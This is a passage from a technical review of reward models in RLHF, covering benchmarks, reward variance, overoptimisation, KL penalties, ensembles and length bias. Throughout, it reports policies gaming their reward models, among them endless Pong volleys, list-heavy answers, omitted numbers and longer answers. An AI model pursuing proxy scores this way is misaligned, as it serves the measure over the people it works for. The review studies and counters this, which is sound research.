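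These conditions may explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. Shi and colleagues point out that RLHF did better in studies with a perfect or good reward signal, while DPO did better in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was fairly weak. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) also shows how much the quality of the model judging responses matters. Online DPO did substantially worse when a small fine-tuned language model replaced a dedicated reward model, although both had about half a billion parameters.

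If DPO falls behind because the policy is too limited, larger policies should narrow the gap. Tang and colleagues found that the gap persisted in larger policies, but *Aletheia* (2026) reports a much smaller gap in larger models trained to judge code. Online reinforcement learning beat DPO by 23.3 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 6.7 points at 14 billion, measured by how well the models picked the best of several programs. At the larger size, DPO matched a partly online method on this measure with less than a quarter of the compute. Judgements in this study could be checked for correctness, so it compares online with offline training and doesn't directly test the value of a learned reward model.

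Shi and colleagues' results show what can happen, but not how often it does. In *DDO-RM*, Zhang and colleagues caution that the sharpest differences come from simplified constructions, and they don't claim that training a reward model first is always better. Their method uses reward scores to set target probabilities for a few candidate answers, then trains the policy to match them. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, a 410-million-parameter policy trained this way ranked the preferred answer higher 56.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% after DPO. Both figures are close to chance, and Zhang and colleagues say a fairer test would compare their method with reinforcement learning that uses the same reward model.

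## How well does a reward model judge answers unlike those it was trained on?

A separate reward model is useful only if it can judge answers that no labeller has seen. The policy generates new answers throughout RLHF, often to new prompts. Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset is a poor guide to this ability, because those pairs usually come from the same kinds of prompts, the same writers and the same labellers as the training pairs.

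Researchers call a difference between the training data and what a model later has to judge a distribution shift. Several things can change:

- the subject, as when a reward model trained on everyday chat has to judge a proof
- the language
- the wording of an answer, while its meaning stays the same
- the writer, since a stronger model, or the policy itself after some training, makes different mistakes from the models that wrote the training answers
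- the users, who may want something other than what the labellers preferred.

Some of these changes reduce accuracy more than others. For example, the explicit reward models that Razin, Lin and colleagues trained on chat lost more accuracy on mathematics and code than on reworded chat answers.

### What the base model contributes

Reward models can judge unfamiliar answers largely because they start out as language models. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* that a useful score depends on what the prompt and the answer mean. A pretrained network already represents meaning, so training it on a label for one answer also changes its scores for answers with similar meanings.

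Even with good representations, a reward model needs training comparisons relevant to the answers it will judge. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers froze Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained only a final linear layer on 10,000 pairs from one of four datasets, and tested each version on UltraFeedback. Training on HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF produced fairly wide gaps between chosen and rejected answers, but those datasets contain few comparisons like those in UltraFeedback. Both versions did worse than one trained on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which covered the test comparisons better.

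Reward models also seem to score answers to different prompts on a common scale, although their training only compares answers to the same prompt. Hasanaliyev and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 4,000 prompts and trained a simple linear model to predict each prompt's average score from the prompt alone. For one reward model, the predictions explained 46% to 59% of the variation in average scores across unseen prompts, depending on which language model wrote the answers. The team offers two explanations, both speculative. Preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few answers each, which may lead the reward model to use a single scale. Some answers, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt.

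A reward model also inherits its base model's strengths and weaknesses. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several base models on the same preference data. Those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, from a family known for its strength in mathematics, scored higher on mathematics than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

A reward model can also inherit values from its base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that scores every token in the vocabulary as a possible answer, then analyses the highest- and lowest-scoring words with tools from psycholinguistics. Reward models built on Llama differed systematically from those built on Gemma. The researchers traced the differences to the probabilities the two base models gave to words. The differences remained when they trained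 their own reward models on both base models and controlled for the source and amount of preference data.

### Tests with a known right answer

The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Guessing gets 50%. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy to about 60–70% on older sets of human preferences. They built RewardBench from 2,985 pairs in which there is a checkable reason to prefer one answer. For example, one program works and the other has a bug, or one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other complies.

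A reward model can sometimes pick the correct answer for the wrong reason, such as its format. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct answer always put its result in a box, while the incorrect one always put it under the heading "Answer". When *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

This is one of 28 changes in reWordBench that should not affect how the two answers are ranked. Some imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases and typing errors. Others are more contrived, such as adding the comment "bad" to every line of the correct program and "good" to every line of the faulty one. All the categories of change substantially lowered the accuracy of the ten leading reward models tested, in many cases to below 50%. Larger models were about as brittle as smaller ones. Under 18 of the 28 changes, the scalar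 reward model that did best on the original pairs was no longer the best.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) addresses a different shortcut. Benchmarks often pair a strong model's answer with a weak model's, so a reward model can pick the better answer by its style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes most of the correct and incorrect answers, and the incorrect ones contain subtle errors. In one example, the incorrect answer about Schrödinger's cat uses "entanglement" instead of "superposition". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the incorrect one 4.47.

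Each RM-Bench answer also comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The hard comparisons pair a plainer correct answer with a more elaborate incorrect one. The reward model with the best average when the benchmark came out was right on only 46.6% of these, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Most of the 1,865 prompts in RewardBench 2 come with four answers, only one of them correct, which makes guessing less successful. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, so a reward model is less likely to have trained on them. One part of the test uses questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and doesn't strongly favour one correct answer over another, such as red over green.

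Top scores have since risen, though by very different amounts. The later figures below are the best results in comparisons from Wu and colleagues for RewardBench, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) for RM-Bench and *Skill-RM* (2026) for RewardBench 2. They are not necessarily records.

| Benchmark | Score from guessing | Top score in the original paper | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50 | 89.0 | 95 or more (March 2025) |
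| RM-Bench | 50 | 70.1 | 96.0 (September 2026) |
| RewardBench 2 | 25 | 84.1 | 85.0 (June 2026) |

A reward model's scores can differ widely between subjects even when its average is high. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) compares a reward model from the developer Skywork with a language model that judges answers against written criteria. Skywork had trained its model on preference data made specifically for safety, and on RewardBench 2 it scored 96.7 on safety, while the other judge scored 72.4. But on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", the Skywork model scored 64.1 and the other judge 81.9.

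These averages don't measure performance in other languages either. Researchers have built a separate benchmark, M-RewardBench, for that.

### When the best answer depends on the user

Most benchmarks treat the better answer as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models can adjust to different preferences. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that varied in features such as formality, length and technical detail, and then wrote a new prompt to suit each answer. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and its matching answer is formal and terse. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, and its matching answer is casual and long.

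The reward model scores four answers to each prompt. Best-of-n accuracy is the percentage of prompts for which the matching answer ranks above the other three, so random guessing would get 25%. The best of 24 reward models, a large Qwen3 language model prompted to rank the four answers together, reached 49.27%. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters reached 49.16%.

The same Skywork model was right in 70.0% of comparisons between two answers. Its best-of-n accuracy is lower because a prompt counts as correct only if the model gets all three comparisons right. Another Skywork model, built on Llama, scored 92.8 on RM-Bench but got only 68.0% of RMGAP's pairs right, so a model that is good at spotting errors isn't necessarily good at matching an answer to its reader.

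Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt. The smaller Skywork-on-Qwen model ranked the four answers in the same order for all three versions of a prompt 58% of the time, compared with only 16% for the large Qwen3 model. Using a bigger language model as the judge improved accuracy more than consistency.

Many of the mistakes behind the best-of-n accuracy of 49% are choices of the wrong style, and the four answers may all be correct, so the figure doesn't mean that reward models choose a bad answer half the time. Some prompts may also suit more than one answer, since language models wrote both the prompts and the answers. People inspected a random 20% of the tasks. The benchmark is easier than real use in one respect, because each prompt contains clues to what the user wants.

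### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it will choose answers in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from Tulu 3, an open language model, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. The reward models' scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

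Accuracy is much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. The same team used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 with PPO. The model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. PPO roughly matched DPO with any reasonably good reward model, whether that reward model scored 50 or 68 on RewardBench 2.

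Malik and colleagues found that some reward models with top benchmark scores improved the policy little or not at all when used in PPO. PPO worked much less well when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, for instance when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train a Tulu policy. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from the prompts used for PPO. Reducing the KL penalty did not close the gap. The researchers therefore advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one.

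Earlier studies had also found a weak link between benchmark scores and results after RLHF. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after RLHF. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of PPO-trained policies, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench. But they tested only four reward models, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

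One reason may be that benchmark answers differ from the policy's. In *It Takes Two*, Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained ten policies and ten reward models of varying quality to answer questions from the Stack Exchange websites, then combined them. Better reward models produced better policies only up to a point. To find out why, they asked people to choose the better of two policies' answers to each of 1,000 questions. The best reward model disagreed with people on about 40% of the pairs, although it had done well on ordinary test data.

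Some of that disagreement is probably noise, since people often disagree with one another. But the policy improved when Lu and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning without the questions on which the reward model and people disagreed. Larger models did not eliminate the mismatch.

### Why training can be slow with an accurate reward model

Even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be a poor choice for reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which measures how much the scores differ among answers that the policy is likely to write:

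variance = E[ (score − average score for the prompt)² ]

Suppose that scores can range from −1 to 1 and that a policy writes four answers to a prompt equally often. One reward model scores them, from worst to best, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. The order is correct, but the scores are close together because most of the model's range is used to separate fluent text from gibberish that the policy never writes. A second reward model scores the same answers 0.2, 0, 0.4 and 0.6, which puts the two worst in the wrong order. The variance of the scores is 0.000125 for the first model and 0.05 for the second.

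Reinforcement learning changes an answer's probability according to how far its score is from the average. The best answer scores 0.015 above average under the accurate model and 0.3 above under the inaccurate one. The inaccurate model therefore pushes the policy towards the best answer 20 times as strongly.

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows this kind of training, however accurate the reward model is. The minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so if the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is 10 times longer. The proof assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples.

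They tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, standing in for people's true preferences. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and other models' answers from UltraFeedback, all labeled by ArmoRM. They also put the scores on a common scale, so that bigger numbers alone couldn't give a reward model a high variance.

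| Share of training prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

A sixth reward model used ArmoRM's scores, squeezed closer together without changing their order. It therefore had perfect accuracy, but its variance was only 0.111, and the policy improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, one of the learned reward models worked better than ArmoRM, whose variance was 0.256. But with longer training on a learned reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

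After one pass, the improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. There were only a handful of reward models, and one was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94.

Variance also depends on the policy, because different policies write different answers. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies, and the reward model that produced the largest improvement differed between policies. For every policy, training with the highest-variance reward model raised that model's scores the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this to produce the best answers.

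Best-of-n sampling doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, even if its scores for different answers are almost equal. This helps explain why benchmark scores predict best-of-n results much better than PPO results.

### What improves generalisation

Larger reward models tend to do better when everything else is similar. In one Skywork series built on Qwen3, the average RM-Bench score rises from 74.4 at 0.6 billion parameters to 82.6 at 8 billion, and the score on hard comparisons rises from 54.8 to 70.1. But the base model and the data can matter more than size. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 scores 92.8, and a version trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 96.0. *Patterning in Practice* reports only 66.9 for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on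 an earlier Skywork dataset, and 67.6 for one of Skywork's own 27-billion-parameter Gemma models.

Broader data also helps. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork data, Tulu data, and both together. The Skywork data was more useful for safety and for recognising answers that stay on topic, and the Tulu data for spotting factual errors. The combination gave the best average score for every base model they tried. A second pass over the data sometimes helped too, despite the risk of overfitting, and eight of their 18 best models had trained for two passes.

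Developers can also train a reward model to ignore changes in wording. Wu and colleagues started with the quality marks in HelpSteer2 and had a language model paraphrase each answer. They then added a penalty to the loss:

loss = (score − mark)² + α · (score − score of the paraphrase)²

Here α sets how strongly training pulls the two scores together. On RewardBench's difficult chat questions, the reWordBench changes lowered a normally trained model's accuracy by 16.6 points, compared with 8.7 points for the model trained with the penalty. The penalty also helped with changes that were nothing like paraphrases, such as stray quotation marks. Adding the paraphrases to the training data as extra examples helped less.

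The more robust reward model was less accurate on the original versions of those questions (66.4%, down from 70.6%) but more accurate on the changed versions (57.7%, up from 54.1%). On safety questions, it was less accurate on both versions, perhaps because HelpSteer2 isn't designed to cover safety. When the team used the two reward models to choose or train on the best of 64 answers, a language model acting as judge preferred the results from the more robust one in up to 59% of cases.

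Training a reward model on comparisons of the policy's own answers makes it better at judging the answers it will have to score, but it becomes much less accurate on other answers unless the training data is a mixture. In the Pythia experiment, using the policy's answers for 75% of the prompts instead of none raised accuracy on such answers by 6.9 points and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback answers by 3.0. Going from 75% to 100% added only 0.4 points on the policy's answers and lowered accuracy on UltraFeedback answers by another 10.2. The policy wrote all of its compared answers before reinforcement learning, so they become less representative as training changes what it writes.

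## What happens when a language model is optimised hard against a reward model?

During training, the language model moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including answers that the reward model overrates. Its answers usually improve at first, but if training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) calls this overoptimisation. The learned score is the proxy reward, and the true preference behind it is the gold reward. Overoptimisation is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

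### Why optimisation finds the errors

On a fixed set of answers, a reward model overrates some and underrates others, so its errors partly cancel. Optimisation makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer, so the errors cancel less. Suppose a policy writes a good answer that deserves a score of 2 and gets 2, and a poor one that deserves 0 but gets 3. Best-of-n keeps the poor one. If the poor answer had scored −3 instead, the error would have done no harm. The more answers the policy samples, the more likely it is that at least one is heavily overrated.

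A reward model's largest errors are often on answers unlike any in its training comparisons, because no label has corrected it there. Reinforcement learning can reach answers that the original policy would almost never have written, because each update builds on the last. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, an agent learned to play endless Pong volleys because the reward model's training comparisons didn't cover that kind of play.

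### Noise and extrapolation

The simplest way to describe a flawed score is:

proxy = gold + noise

If the gold reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed around zero, the average gold reward of answers with a given proxy score is:

average gold = proxy · Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

Suppose both variances are 1. An answer is then worth half its score on average. The best of 16 answers scores about 2.5 and is worth about 1.25, while the best of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. A higher score still means a better answer on average, so noise of this kind wastes some of the optimisation but can't make the gold reward fall.

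Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall, which they think is mostly due to extrapolation. A reward model may learn a pattern that holds throughout its training data, such as a link between longer answers and better ones, and apply it to answers far outside that range. The resulting errors all favour the same kind of answer, so they don't cancel out, and optimisation produces more answers of that kind.

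Noise can also make the gold reward fall if very large errors are common enough. Errors are called heavy-tailed when extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such errors, selecting for higher and higher scores can bring the gold reward back to where it started.

A simplified example shows how rare errors can do this. Suppose gold rewards have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model is exact except that one answer in 10,000, at random, gets 100 extra points. If the reward model picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers, its choice has an average gold reward of about 2.5. Among 10,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the extra points, and such an answer is chosen even if it is poor, so the average gold reward drops to about 1.6.

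### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues needed so many judgements that using people would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as a "gold" model instead. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the one that the gold model scored higher as preferred. The team trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored its answers with the gold model. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

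The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods, but the curves had different shapes:

best-of-n: gold = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. This β is not the weight on the KL penalty. The team chose the formulas because they fitted the data. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

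For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 16 answers therefore costs 1.84 nats. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

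In this example, sampling 16 answers gives 79% of the greatest possible gain. Getting the other 21% takes 1,400 answers, almost 90 times as many, and sampling more than that makes the chosen answers worse.

The two coefficients roughly match the two kinds of error. The proxy score rose approximately in proportion to d. If noise were the only problem, the gold reward would also rise in a straight line, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the lower slope to noise and the downward bend, set by β, mostly to extrapolation. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold reward fell.

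Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to overoptimise them. At 10 nats, best-of-n can therefore be past its peak in answer quality while reinforcement learning is still well short of its own. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The amount of preference data mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

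### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use, the greatest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n draws is about σ√(2 log n) above average. With K nats to spend, a policy can pick the best of roughly e^K answers. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others. Whichever limit is lower determines the gain:

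gain ≤ σ√( 2 min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt is p. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a well-chosen set of comparisons can come within a constant factor of this limit, even with noisy labels.

Because the formula has a square root of a logarithm, more data raises the ceiling very slowly. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises √log M from 3.03 to 3.39, or about 12%. The formula also implies that the KL divergence should grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more nats, whatever the value of p.

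To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each proxy. They also reweighted the answers as an ideal KL-penalised policy would.

With clean labels, √log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold reward across dataset sizes. With noise that changed about a third of the labels, it still explained about 95% to 96%. A straight line in M explained only about half of the variation.

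The exact shape is less certain than it appears from these figures. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well as its square root with clean labels and slightly better with noisy ones. Aouad and colleagues increased M only by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the results don't show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. They didn't train a policy or collect human labels.

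### What a gold model can miss

Using a model as the gold standard makes thousands of measurements practical, but they show only how far the proxy departs from that model. If people choose answers that merely look good, a gold model trained on their choices will favour those answers too, and the experiment can't detect the error. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models tend to make similar errors, so a policy that exploits the proxy may also score too highly on the gold model.

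In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues judged the same policies with two models. One was trained on the same preference data as the reward models being optimised against, and the other was a general language model that had not seen that data. Judged by the general model, the answers got worse with further optimisation in more cases.

In a more recent example from creative writing, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on pairs of Reddit stories labelled by readers' votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They used this model to train smaller judges, which they then used for online DPO. The judges picked the better of two stories, either directly or after writing out their reasoning.

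One judge that wrote out its reasoning agreed with the gold model on more than 80% of human-written stories. The policy trained with it reached a gold Elo rating of 803, then fell to 501, below the 542 that a policy trained with the untuned version of that judge had reached by the same point in training.

Judges that answered directly were less accurate on the human stories, but policies trained with them reached higher peak scores from the gold model in seven of eight comparisons. But the gold model also answered directly, so it may have shared some of their preferences. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated policy trained with a direct judge began with the same line. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy and preferred the direct judge's policy in only 42. The gold model's strong preference may therefore not reflect a real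 difference in quality.

### KL penalties

The KL penalty is the usual protection against overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that a stronger penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Stopping early is still useful if developers know when to stop, but a fixed limit on KL divergence restricts a move towards clearer explanations as much as an equally large move towards nonsense that scores well.

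Some harmful changes to a policy barely increase its KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose the reference model produces a certain worthless answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 10,000 points. If the policy produces that answer once in a thousand attempts instead, the average score rises by about 10. The KL divergence is only 0.006 nats, and the other 99.9% of answers are no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can always achieve arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence.

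Current reward models may not have errors this extreme. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models would score unusually highly. Using the best one in 1% of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03 while increasing the KL divergence by about 13 nats. They prove that a weak enough KL penalty allows arbitrarily large gains in gold reward if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent.

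A strong KL penalty can also hold back real improvement. When Raychev and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight in online DPO from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to over 1,100. Those runs were fairly short, though, and may have ended before the strongly penalised policies could improve much or the weakly penalised ones could get worse.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

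If reward models make different errors, training several and combining their scores should make any one model harder to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to combine them. Suppose that four of five reward models give a strange answer 3 points and the fifth gives it −2, while all five give an ordinary answer 1.5:

| Rule | Strange answer | Ordinary answer |
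|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Minimum | −2.0 | 1.5 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The mean still favours the strange answer. The other two rules are pessimistic, because they give a low score when the models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules are versions of one formula, or approximations to it:

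combined score = −β log( average of e^(−r/β) )

The formula gives roughly the mean score when β is very large and roughly the minimum when β is close to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it subtracts the variance divided by 2β from the mean. Developers can use the weight on the KL penalty as β, so they don't have to choose the size of this deduction separately.

That shortcut can fail badly when β is small. At a β of 0.1, it gives −23, even though no model's score was below −2. The full formula gives −1.8. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains the best policy.

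Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on real preference data. In some ensembles, all five models came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning, while in others each came from a separate pretraining run. Models from different pretraining runs were about equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but when any two of them chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time.

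For Reddit summaries chosen by best-of-n, the win rate over the original policy was 85.3% with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of reward models that shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble of models pretrained separately. Reinforcement learning gave a similar pattern, with separately pretrained ensembles overoptimising least often. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as combining them with more pessimistic rules.

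But no ensemble can correct an error that all its members make. When the team trained an assistant against the ensemble, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. A model the team trained to write factually accurate summaries began to leave out numbers. All the reward models in the ensemble rewarded these changes, so a pessimistic rule had no disagreement to penalise.

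*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model on the combined judgements of several language models. Late in training, the combined reward kept rising while accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell, as had happened with a single judge.

Pessimism doesn't have to depend on disagreement. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, fine-tune a single reward model to be more sceptical of its own favourites. At each step, the policy writes several answers and the reward model picks the best. Training then minimises:

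score of the picked answers − score of reference answers + β · (loss on the human comparisons)

The first two terms lower the scores of answers that win best-of-n. The last term, weighted by β, stops the reward model from lowering them so much that it no longer fits people's choices. An answer similar to ones that people clearly preferred should keep its high score, while one that scores well only because the reward model is extrapolating can lose it.

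On Reddit summaries, this raised the best-of-n win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The team then ran PPO with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the reference model but still performed about as well as DPO and other leading methods, or better. This suggests that a large KL divergence isn't harmful in itself. But the evidence covers only summaries and film reviews, and the guarantee proved by Xu and colleagues holds only when the preference data covers the kinds of answers a good policy would produce.

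### Fresh comparisons

The most direct remedy is to keep collecting human comparisons as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each, the final gold reward rises by:

β · d · log k

Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so the second round helps as much as the third and fourth together. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It also leaves the loss from noise unchanged.

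Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy of 410 million parameters, using a larger gold model in place of people to judge outputs. After the first round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, falling below its starting level. When they retrained the reward model in later rounds and restarted the policy from the supervised model each time, the gold reward stayed positive even at high divergences.

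Training on all the comparisons collected so far worked best. Training on only the latest ones also prevented the collapse, even though the reward model had no more data than in the first round. So the benefit came partly from comparisons of the policy's newer answers and partly from having more comparisons. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

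The safest way to start each round was from the supervised model. When the team continued from the previous round's policy instead, an overoptimised policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model. By then it wrote a narrower range of answers, so reinforcement learning had fewer good ones to reinforce. Restarting avoids this but discards any real progress the policy has made.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

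DPO can overoptimise too, even though it has no separate score to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used three direct methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL restraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

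As the restraint weakened and the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. With weak restraint, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

IPO was less prone to the problem than DPO, as were the 6.9-billion-parameter models compared with the smallest ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy made almost no difference, but the reward model stayed the same size. A larger DPO model has both a larger policy and a larger implicit reward model.

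The cause is again a lack of data about most possible answers. Suppose there are three possible answers, A, B and C, and the dataset contains one label for A over B and one for B over A. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the policy also gives them equal probability. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives A and B 50% each, or gives them 1% each and puts the remaining 98% on C, which nobody has judged.

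An explicit reward model trained on the same labels couldn't reliably score C either, but it doesn't determine how often the policy writes C. In DPO, the same network supplies both the reward and the answers. In a small artificial problem, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three direct methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early, but they can't tell when to stop from the usual training measurements. Among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Developers therefore have to generate answers from several checkpoints and compare the quality of those answers.

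## Why do reward models favour long and heavily formatted answers?

The best-known way for a policy to exploit its reward model is to write longer answers. Reward models tend to score longer answers higher than their content merits, which is called length bias. The bias starts in the preference pairs, where the chosen answer is more often the longer one. A network can detect length more easily than accuracy or relevance, so the reward model relies on it too heavily, and optimisation then makes the policy's answers longer.

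### From preference pairs to longer answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced these steps in three datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open-ended questions. Stack takes its labels from users' votes on technical questions. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one after being instructed to be unhelpful. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO on each dataset and used language models to compare the policies' answers with the supervised model's.

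| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
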